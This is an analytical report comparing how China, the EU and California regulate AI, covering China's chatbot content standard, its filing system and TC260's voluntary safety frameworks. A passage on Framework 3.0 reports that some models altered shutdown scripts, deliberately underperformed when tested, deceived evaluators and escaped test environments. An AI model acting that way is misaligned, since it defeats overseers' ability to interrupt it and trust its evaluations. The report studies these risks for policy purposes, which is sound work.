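# Do risk-averse countries regulate catastrophic AI risk, or mainly speech, privacy and consumer harm? China, the European Union and the United States compared

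## What counts as regulating catastrophic AI risk

Governments regulate artificial intelligence to prevent different dangers. Some rules are meant to stop chatbots from producing forbidden speech. Others protect job applicants, patients or children from unfair or carelessly built systems. A smaller, newer group covers the risk that a very capable model helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developers' control. A government can therefore regulate AI heavily without addressing the gravest dangers.

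Two texts from 2025 address such different risks that a company could meet every requirement of one and still fail the other. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a national standard for chatbots and other generative AI services. Under its assessment method, a provider assembles at least 500 questions that its model must refuse to answer, covering 17 kinds of content, from incitement to subvert the state to discrimination by age or occupation. The provider also assembles another 500 questions, on subjects such as Chinese history and heroic martyrs, that the model must not refuse. The standard lists 31 risks, but help with a biological weapon is not among them. The State of California's SB 53 (2025) requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a procedure for finding out whether a model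 could give someone expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It does not list answers that a model must refuse to give.

### Two senses of "safety culture"

"Safety culture" has too narrow a meaning to describe what separates the two governments. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase in 1986 in its report on the review meeting that followed the Chernobyl accident. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the panel defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives nuclear safety issues the attention they deserve. The panel was thinking mainly of the people who run power plants. It warned that good procedures are not enough if staff carry them out mechanically, and it wanted a questioning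 attitude at every level. In an AI company, the same idea would cover whether engineers report a worrying test result and whether managers delay a launch because of it.

National risk culture means the shared attitudes in a country about which dangers matter and how far the state should act before anyone has proved harm. It includes how readily people accept the precautionary principle, the view that a serious possible harm can justify regulation before anyone has established how likely it is. In this report, "risk-averse" describes a country's risk culture, not the habits of particular laboratories, which can be careful under lax laws or careless under strict ones.

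The IAEA panel also wrote about countries, but it described law as shaping people's attitudes to safety. In its account, legislation sets "the national basis for Safety Culture", and governments that back their laws with well-staffed, independent regulators foster "national climates" in which people attend to safety every day. Explaining AI rules by national risk culture assumes the reverse. A country with cautious citizens and strict rules fits both accounts, so finding the two together does little to show which is right.

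### Three kinds of rule

Content controls govern what an AI system may say or show, and include political censorship, labels on synthetic images and bans on certain pictures. Individual-harm rules protect particular people, as consumers, workers, children or data subjects, from harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Catastrophic-risk rules address the risk that AI will cause mass casualties or damage in the billions, through misuse or loss of control.

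A single document can contain more than one kind of regulation. The Chinese standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "socialist core values", which is plainly content control. The same list has nine entries on discrimination and others on defamation, privacy and the unauthorised use of a person's likeness, so censorship is only part of what the standard covers.

Rules on catastrophic risk mostly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. Legislators have usually identified these models in advance with a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of calculations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. The EU AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024, *Comparative Global AI Regulation*), and California sets it at 10^26. Both thresholds use training compute as a proxy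 for what a model can do, and don't directly measure specific capabilities, such as helping to build weapons.

The dangers come in two main forms. In catastrophic misuse, people use AI to carry out mass-casualty attacks or very large cyberattacks. The user intends the harm, and the model may be working exactly as its developers built it to. In a loss of control, people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that regaining control is then "either extremely costly or impossible".

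Loss of control differs from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to Bengio and colleagues, misalignment makes a loss of control more likely, but the system also needs the abilities to bring one about, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can also lose control through sufficient disruption alone, without any AI gaining control for itself. A law that required only tests for unintended aims would not cover that case.

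A comparison of laws depends heavily on how broadly "loss of control" is defined. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events from public information, quotes a policy practitioner who finds the term "poorly defined to date". On the loosest reading, it includes a chatbot getting round one of its own safeguards. Almost any rule about chatbots would then count as a catastrophic-risk rule, including China's refusal tests. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the Safety Report's wording because that wording limits the term to catastrophic and existential cases. This narrower reading is more useful for sorting laws.

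Experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss of control is. A legislature that regulates this risk has to act before the evidence is conclusive, so its decision is a good place to look for the influence of national risk culture.

### How large a catastrophe is

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) arrive at a similar threshold of at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they find consistent with both SB 53 and the top tier of China's relief plan for natural disasters. As a working definition, an AI catastrophe is a single event that kills or seriously injures dozens of people or more,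 or causes roughly a billion dollars or more in damage.

China's thresholds are closer to California's for deaths than for financial losses. The State Council's *Regulations on the Reporting, Investigation and Handling of Work Safety Accidents* (2007) place a workplace accident in China's gravest class if it causes at least 30 deaths, 100 serious injuries or 100 million yuan (about 14 million dollars) in direct losses. California's financial threshold is some seventy times higher. The Chinese thresholds also apply to industrial accidents, whereas California's were written for AI. China's general plan for emergencies, the CPC Central Committee and State Council's *National Emergency Response Plan* (2025), sorts disasters and accidents into four tiers but leaves the numerical thresholds to other rules.

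Some researchers set a far higher threshold. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives "several million fatalities" as an example of catastrophic harm. The lower threshold suits a comparison of laws because it is close to the one legislators and emergency planners use.

Because the definition requires a single event, a rule against bad medical advice from chatbots counts as an individual-harm rule, even though such advice could kill more people over ten years than one attack with a pathogen. The three classes sort rules by the kind of event they address, not by how important the harms are.

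### Where the classes overlap

A rule that forbids AI systems from giving instructions for making a nerve agent can be classed as both a content control and a catastrophic-risk rule. It restricts what a model may output, and its purpose is to prevent mass death.

Rules with vaguer wording are harder to classify. The Chinese standard's list includes content that endangers national security and content that promotes terrorism. Neither entry mentions weapons, but an official could read either as covering the nerve agent. A provider could equally fill its question bank for both entries with political slogans.

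SB 53 excludes risks from information that anyone can already find, in much the same form, from a source other than an AI model. This exception helps distinguish regulating catastrophic risk from regulating speech, because it fits a concern with how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. A rule against speech as such would have little reason to include it, since a censor who objects to a slogan will object even if it has already appeared elsewhere.

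A single category of risk can likewise include both individual harm and catastrophe. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary text that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Zhang and colleagues, four risks get special attention in the Code: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of human behaviour. A system that manipulates one customer is a matter for consumer protection, but manipulation on a large enough scale might threaten a whole society.

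### Four questions for every body of rules

Officials can name a danger in a document without obliging anyone to do anything about it. Four questions separate naming from regulating:

1. Which harms does the text name?
2. Is it binding?
3. What must a developer do before or after release?
4. Who enforces it, and have they done so?

A text's wording is the easiest thing to check and to overrate. TC260, for example, is China's national cybersecurity standards committee and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content and AI services. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (SAC/TC260, 2024), the forerunner to the 2025 standard, tells providers in its general provisions to be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the danger that people use AI to write malware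 or create biological or chemical weapons. That is a strikingly complete list of catastrophic risks for a Chinese technical document of early 2024.

The same document lists 31 risks that providers had to assess, but none of those dangers is among them. A provider had to report on how its model handled subversion, discrimination and trade secrets, but could complete the assessment without asking the model a single question about pathogens. The instruction to "pay close attention" did not require providers to run any test, submit any result or stay under any limit, so an inspector could not have checked compliance. The 2025 national standard drops the passage from its requirements.

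Whether a rule is legally binding matters because companies can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive to keep. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty AI companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, which are written policies on which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. Zhang and colleagues count eight that have not done so, including all three Chinese companies that signed. They also note that in February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer that published the first such policy, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate. Voluntary texts can still have effects, and officials sometimes turn them into law later.

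Even a binding rule can require very little. Publishing a policy is easier than passing a test, and a duty to report accidents does not prevent the first one. A check before release can keep a dangerous model off the market, but a check after release may come too late if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. The developer cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

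Enforcement is the hardest of the four to establish from documents. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the 2025 standard, cautions that the text does not necessarily show how officials will apply it. The same is true of EU and California law. When a law carries large fines but has produced no cases, companies may be restraining themselves because of it or ignoring it, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which for some time.

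These distinctions also affect how much weight to give official statements of concern. Zhang and colleagues read China's 2025 emergency plan as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risk, because it lists AI security among the things to monitor, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. But the list also includes plant pests and unusual movements in financial markets, and the plan gives AI developers no duties. It is evidence of high-level attention but rather weak evidence of regulation. Zhang and colleagues also find that China's measures mainly target content and security harms, and that catastrophic risk has entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents.

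### Two candidate explanations

If China, the European Union and the United States regulate AI risk differently, the explanation could be cultural or institutional. In the cultural explanation, each country's rules follow its people's shared attitudes about which dangers matter and how early the state should step in. In the institutional explanation, the rules depend on who has the power to make them, what those people stand to lose, and which agencies and laws were already in place. Chun and colleagues combine the two when they write that each system reflects "distinct cultural, political and economic perspectives". Distinguishing between them requires cases in which a country's attitudes and its institutions would lead to different rules.

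## China's binding rules: what a chatbot must pass before release

China's rules for chatbots grew out of its control of online media. By the time chatbots became popular, the CAC had written rules for the algorithms that choose items for news feeds and had just finished rules for deepfakes. A company launching a chatbot in China must comply with parts of both, and with the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023.

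### From news feeds to generative AI

The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. In DigiChina's translation of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations" and may not manipulate lists of trending topics. The rules also protect individuals. Users can switch recommendations off, companies that assign work by algorithm must protect workers' pay and rest, and sellers may not exploit a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices.

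The same rules created the filing system that chatbots now go through. A provider whose service could influence public opinion has ten working days from launch to send the regulator details of the algorithm and a self-assessment. If the paperwork is complete, the regulator must issue a filing number within 30 working days, and the written rules set no standard the service must meet to get one.

Rules on "deep synthesis" took effect on 10 January 2023. The term covers software that generates or edits text, speech, images, video or virtual scenes. The CAC and two ministries completed the rules in November 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The definition in AGORA's copy of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) already includes question-and-answer dialogue. Providers must keep to the "correct political direction", check users' real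 identities, and review what users type and what the software produces. If a tool can alter someone's face or voice, the provider must prompt its users to get that person's consent.

The CAC and six other agencies then issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). In AGORA's copy, Article 4 opens with a duty to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The article makes this duty concrete by listing forbidden content, from inciting subversion or separatism to obscenity and false information. The article's other four items cover discrimination, commercial rights, personal rights, and the transparency and accuracy of the service.

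A provider also bears a content producer's legal responsibility for what its model writes, much as a publisher would. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, consider the exact scope of this responsibility unclear because users prompt the content.

### Which services have to file

Generative AI services need a security assessment and a filing only if they have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The CAC had defined this phrase in 2018 for ordinary internet services. In AppInChina's translation (2018), the definition covers forums, chat rooms, short videos, livestreams and similar services, as well as any other service that gives people a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise them to take specific action. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media policy, sees the 2018 rules as an attempt to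 prepare for shocks from new technologies and neutralise them in advance.

The definition sets no minimum for users, computing power or ability, and officials have read it broadly. Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023) reported 41 entries on the first list under the deep synthesis rules. They included the customer-service algorithm of Meituan, a company best known for delivering meals, although few people would look to it for political opinions.

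The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. According to Sun and Zeng, an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account supports reading this exemption as covering internal use and supply between such organisations. They add that the older rules on recommendation and deep synthesis contain no such exemption, so those rules may still apply to a service for business customers.

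Under the Interim Measures, a modest public chatbot may need an assessment while a far stronger internal model does not. Exempting internal models makes sense if the worry is public opinion, since text that nobody outside a company reads cannot sway the public. It makes less sense for catastrophic risk, because a laboratory's most capable model could escape its developers' control, or thieves could copy it, before the public has used it.

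Some of this research also falls under measures on ethics review that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued in April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must now set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Much depends on supporting standards that Chinese institutes have yet to write.

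### What the final text softened

The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures in April 2023 and took comments for a month. Sun and Zeng think feedback from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from government-linked research institutes, shaped several of the changes that followed. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) connected the looser final text to China's wish to compete for leadership in AI.

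DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) required everything a model generated to be "true and accurate", which no developer of language models could guarantee. In the biggest concession, the final text instead calls for effective measures to increase accuracy. The draft also required providers to ensure that training data was true and accurate, and the final text relaxes this rule in the same way. The draft gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat a forbidden output. The final version keeps retraining as one of the remedies but sets no deadline.

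The draft would have required every public service to undergo a security assessment, but the final text requires this only of services that meet the public opinion test. It also drops the draft's fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about 14,000 dollars), though regulators can still suspend a service and apply penalties from other laws. The final text also drops a duty to check users' real names, but this made little difference to chatbots because the deep synthesis rules already required such checks.

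Some of the softening weakened protections for individuals. The final text dropped the draft's ban on profiling users from what they typed. But the agencies kept almost all of the list of banned political content. They removed a vague ban on content that might upset economic or social order, and added bans on content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image.

The draft also required providers to suspend or cut off users they found writing malicious software, a form of misuse that could become catastrophic at a large enough scale. The final version refers only to "illegal activities", which presumably still include writing malware for an attack.

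### Taking a new chatbot through filing

Suppose a start-up in Beijing has trained its own model and wants to offer the public a chatbot. It needs a full filing, and its guide is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. The standard replaced TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, and kept nearly all of its numbers. If the start-up had built the chatbot on another company's filed model, it would only have to register with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), under the procedure described in the CAC's notice on recent filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

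Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the company may not use any of the source. It repeats the check on the data it has collected, then filters everything that remains. Staff read at least 4,000 random items, at least 96% of which must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

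Next the company builds its tests. It needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, that covers all 31 listed risks. It also needs the two banks of 500 questions each, one with questions the model must refuse and the other with questions it must not refuse.

The company then tests the model on at least 1,000 questions from the large bank, with people judging the answers, and again on at least 1,000 with automated judging. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company also tests the model on at least 300 questions from each refusal bank. If it uses exactly 300 from each, the model must refuse at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and may refuse no more than 15 of those it should answer. The second limit prevents a model that refuses everything from passing.

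A 90% pass mark allows up to 100 bad answers in every 1,000. That may be tolerable for stray insults or factual mistakes, but it would be far too lenient for help with a biological weapon, where one useful answer could be enough. So regulators could not turn this into a test for catastrophic risk just by adding weapons to the list.

The company may assess itself or hire an outside body. Under SAC/TC260's 2024 document, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legality signed the assessment report. A company that missed a requirement could say so, explain why, and conclude that it partly met the requirements. The document did not specify whether such a company could still file, leaving the decision to officials.

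The start-up submits its report through the CAC's local office. Officials in Beijing say the average wait has fallen to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). In Beijing, 216 models had completed filing by February 2026. Once the filing is complete, the company must display the model's name and filing number in its app.

The law is less clear that all this must happen before launch. The draft Measures required an assessment first, but the final text omits that condition and refers to the 2022 procedure, which allows filing up to ten working days after launch. In practice, filing seems to work as permission. Sun and Zeng cite a report that by early September 2023 eleven companies had completed filings and "received approval" to serve the public. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that the CAC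 may take down public services that have not filed.

After launch, the company must employ enough monitoring staff for the size of its service and suspend users who keep entering illegal content. When it finds illegal output, the company must stop that output, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must reassess the model after any important update. If inspectors come, it must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works.

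### The 31 risks

The standard's list follows Article 4 of the Interim Measures, with one category for each of the article's five points. The minimum numbers of keywords and questions differ by category.

| Category | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, pornography, false information | 200 | 50 |
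| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region or health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | None | 20 |
| Personal rights | 7 | Defamation, loss of privacy, harm to health | None | 20 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 2 | Gross scientific error, useless answers | None | 20 |

The eight risks in the first row cover both politics and social order. Regulators in many democracies would recognise the entries on terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, but probably not the one on harming the image of the state. The minimums in the table account for only 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords and 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, so a provider has considerable freedom in choosing the rest.

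None of the 31 entries mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The closest are the entries on national security and terrorism, and a catch-all for other content that laws and regulations prohibit. The catch-all would cover instructions for a weapon if another law banned them.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China left the 2024 document's warning about long-term risks and weapons out of the 2025 standard without replacing it. The new standard has more on security, including checks for hidden backdoors and monitoring for attempts to steal data, but these provisions protect the model from attackers rather than test whether it could help them.

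Officials may still worry about these dangers despite omitting the warning. The 2025 standard consists mostly of items that an assessor can mark as compliant or not, and the warning did not fit that form. TC260 also covers these dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance.

The 2025 standard is looser in other ways too. The list of risks was a formal part of the 2024 document but is now in an appendix "for reference", along with the question banks and refusal rates. Only the 90% pass mark for generated content remains in the main text. The standard no longer requires providers that build on someone else's model to choose one that has completed filing. But the tests must now cover every language and type of content that a service offers, and the standard adds requirements for models that run on a user's own device.

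### Labels and companion services

China also requires labels on AI-generated content. Under the deep synthesis rules, providers must attach a mark that does not interfere with use, and add a conspicuous label where content could mislead people, as with cloned voices, swapped faces or chatbots that imitate a person. Nobody may remove or hide these labels. Separate labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, according to FairNow's *What are China's Generative AI Laws?* Labelling is a content control that serves the state's interest in suppressing rumours, but it also helps protect people from fraud.

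The rules on human-like companion services are closer to consumer and child protection. The CAC and four other agencies issued them in April 2026, and they apply to AI that offers "continuous emotional interaction". According to Concordia AI, since 15 July 2026 providers may not offer minors virtual partners or family members. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use a companion service, and providers must build separate modes for different age groups. The rules also forbid content that could lead minors to imitate unsafe behaviour or develop extreme emotions.

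The agencies relaxed their December 2025 draft for adults. The draft required a human to take over the conversation in a crisis, such as when a user talked of suicide, while the final rules require providers to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The final rules also exclude tutoring bots and productivity assistants. Concordia AI interprets the changes as removing duties that companies would have struggled to carry out at scale. According to Chambers, companion services with a million registered users need a security assessment from the CAC, and app stores must check that a companion service complies before listing it.

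The agencies eased the burden on companies in 2023 and again in 2026. But they kept the political list in 2023 and strengthened protections for children in 2026, so both seem to be priorities on which industry has little room to bargain.

### Censorship or ordinary safety

Critics see these rules mainly as an extension of censorship. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) argues that the authorities increasingly build political requirements into the design and operation of AI systems. The standard gives this view some support, since subversion and separatism get twice as many keywords as discrimination, and consumer fraud has no separate entry. Providers must also apply the political tests to their training data, so a model may never learn some of the content it is barred from producing.

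Defenders of China's rules describe them as ordinary public protection. *规范算法推荐 发展科技法理*, a Chinese commentary on the 2022 rules, presents them as a response to widespread concern about recommendation algorithms and as a protection of citizens' rights. The CAC gave a similar account of the deep synthesis rules, which Global Times reported were meant to curb risks and help the industry develop in a healthy way. The text of the rules also supports this view. Twenty-three of the 31 risks fall outside the category of core socialist values, and workers, older people and children have all gained specific protections since 2022.

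The Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security", and the translators of the SAC/TC260 document had to choose between them. An official who uses it can mean both a child's wellbeing and the stability of the state. This helps explain why officials put political censorship and safety measures in one list, though censorship is not a safety measure in the usual English sense.

The bank of questions that a model must not refuse includes China's political system, beliefs and history, so a developer cannot simply have its model avoid politics. The answers must still be free of the eight risks in the first category. A chatbot that must discuss the political system without harming the state's image will tend to repeat the official account, which may serve the authorities better than refusing to answer.

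Zou and Zhang, two legal scholars, conclude that the Interim Measures address various risks of public generative AI, "particularly those concerning information content safety and security". That fairly describes the rules as a whole. Officials have yielded least on censorship, but it is far from the only part of the rules that places real duties on companies.

### The four questions

China's binding rules cover two of this report's three classes, content controls and individual-harm rules, but include no catastrophic-risk rule.

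The Interim Measures are binding. The national standard is formally a recommendation, as the "T" in its number indicates, but it was written to support filing and gives regulators criteria for judging a service. A company that ignored it would have to satisfy the CAC in some other way. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

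Developers' main duties apply before release and consist of data checks, question banks and an assessment report. The standard sets numerical limits that a model can fail, so developers must do more than publish a policy. Their duties after release concern illegal content and complaints. Neither set of duties includes an evaluation of dangerous abilities.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads enforcement, and many services have gone through its filing system. Cui (2025), writing in China Daily, counted 64 filed services in December 2023. There were 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC counted 1,245 on 31 October 2026, along with 955 registered applications that run on filed models. The filed services include DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to Xinhua's *346 generative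 AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). These totals count only successful filings, so they do not show how many applicants failed or gave up.

Officials also act against services that are already running. According to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), the CAC announced in July 2026 that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal content. That is over six times as many products as the two registers together held three months later, so most of them had probably never filed. Individuals can also face prosecution. Chambers reports a criminal case against the founder of a service called Alien Chat over pornography that its AI generated.

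## China's guidance and export controls on frontier AI

Chinese officials write about biological weapons, self-replicating AI and models that deceive their testers, but mostly in documents that companies are free to ignore. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024. In October 2026, two ministries proposed requiring export licences for China's most capable models. These controls would be binding, but they would apply only when a technology leaves the country.

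### One framework, three versions

The Chinese standards committee TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. According to the official English text, copied by the European standards office SESEC as *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the framework was meant to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of diplomatic proposals from 2023. The committee warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It advised developers to keep sensitive data from these fields out of their training sets.

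In the first version of the framework, TC260 also said it could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to Reuters' summary in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens this version to a declaration of goals and principles.

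In version 2.0, released in September 2025, TC260 outlined how people might lose control of AI. An AI's intelligence could suddenly leap further than expected, and the system would then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The committee added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to Reuters, an expert commentary on the CAC's website later said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

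The 2025 passage on weapons was also more specific. It said that models learn the basic theory of such weapons from their training data and that search tools can add to it, so extremists might evade existing controls on this knowledge. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the 2025 version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

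TC260 published version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. According to the official notice of the release, 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the CAC guided the work and its data and technology centre was one of the drafters.

The new version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), treats deception as a defect of existing models. It lists made-up answers first, and also warns that a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. It then describes cases that industry has reported. Some models that were ordered to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Models have also broken out of a test environment into real computer systems to get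 higher scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests measure what they are meant to.

The preface to version 3.0 refers to signs that AI is already speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement. It calls for vigilance over whether the technology's pace and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. On misuse, TC260 pays particular attention to hacking. Attackers can now direct complex operations in plain language, and might build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. The committee also considers the possibility that an agent with a legitimate task decides on its own that an attack would help and carries one out.

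In the opening principles of Version 3.0, TC260 also calls for efforts to "actively study consensus norms for responding to catastrophic AI risks". This is a commitment to study norms, which is well short of adopting any. The same sentence makes AI innovation the "first priority".

### What a voluntary framework can do

None of the framework's three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 "is not mandatory" but that regulators may follow it when they oversee companies. In a fuller Chinese text of the interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen compares it to a ruler that officials can use to measure a company's conduct. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no law, but its next dealings with the CAC may be harder.

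Guidance from TC260 can become firmer over time. Its 2024 document on chatbots became a national standard, but lost its warning about weapons and self-copying AI in the process. The precedent therefore gives only mild support to the expectation that the framework's passages on catastrophic risk will become duties.

Testing is another weak point. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in the same report that China still lacked routine specialist testing of models' safety guardrails. A requirement to test for dangerous abilities would face the same shortage.

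### Xi Jinping on human control

Chinese leader Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". It was his first appearance at the event, according to *AI Safety in China* (2026), a newsletter by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) also quotes him calling on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American research institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI, takes this as a sign that Beijing is willing to coordinate with other countries.

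Xi also listed four things to build: laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning, and emergency response. Two months later, TC260 included the same four, in the same order, in version 3.0. A leader's wording can evidently enter Chinese guidance very quickly, but this addition imposed no duty on developers.

The leadership's advisers had encountered the idea earlier. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on the 2025 conference reports that Zheng Nanning warned there that recursive self-improvement could lead to a loss of control. Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI that April.

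Diplomacy probably explains some of the language. At the 2026 conference, 29 countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. A government that wants to lead such a body has reason to sound responsible about AI. Other officials stress a more traditional threat, from a foreign rival. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, Reuters reported. Stricter rules for Chinese developers would do little to reduce that threat.

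A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded before Xi's July speech, thought that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it". The speech settled the government's wording on AI safety, but less clearly its policy.

### Emergencies, agents and a benchmark

The 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security as something for the authorities to monitor, and TC260 issued guidelines on responding to AI incidents that September. Both mainly concern what happens after something has gone wrong. Legislators also added AI to the Cybersecurity Law that autumn, but according to AI Safety in China, the revision created no new binding duties for developers.

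In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with much less supervision than a chatbot. Reuters reports that developers are to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The agencies list "operational loss of control" among the risks and want users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The phrase covers much more than catastrophe, since it would include an agent deleting a company's files. TC260's 90-page study of agents, which identifies 11 threats, has a similar emphasis. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* finds that the study deals mainly with near-term problems such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools.

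The May guidelines have limited legal force, although Reuters uses the word "require" to describe them. China's Administrative Penalty Law allows only laws, regulations and formal rules to create penalties. Guidelines can set out how officials should apply an existing rule, but officials can punish a company for departing from them only if it has also broken a law, regulation or formal rule.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tests models against its own benchmark. On 10 February 2026 it released version 2.0, which added a category called frontier safety. According to AI Safety in China, the category covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. A state-backed body therefore now runs tests close to those that a catastrophic-risk rule would need. But developers do not have to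 take part, and a poor score does not keep a model off the market.

CAICT had earlier ranked loss of control fairly low. In a report that AI Safety in China describes, it set priorities by weighing the severity and likelihood of each harm and the maturity of the technology. It rated data leaks by chatbots a medium priority, because they do limited damage but happen often. It rated loss of control "medium-low", judging the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term and the technology immature, and recommended long-term monitoring.

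CAICT's method conflicts with the precautionary principle because it lets low likelihood offset much of a risk's severity and treats a technology's immaturity as a reason to wait. The ranking comes from a single think tank whose parent ministry also promotes the industry, and version 3.0 has since described some of the warning signs as already present. Still, the ranking is consistent with the government's approach so far of watching the risk and postponing binding rules.

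A general AI law could change that. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research on such a law. Scholars have been writing drafts for years. One from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require a permit for AI products on a "negative list" of risky uses. More expert drafts appeared in autumn 2026. These drafts show what Chinese lawyers consider possible, but they have no legal force, and the government need not adopt any part of them.

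### The powers the state already has

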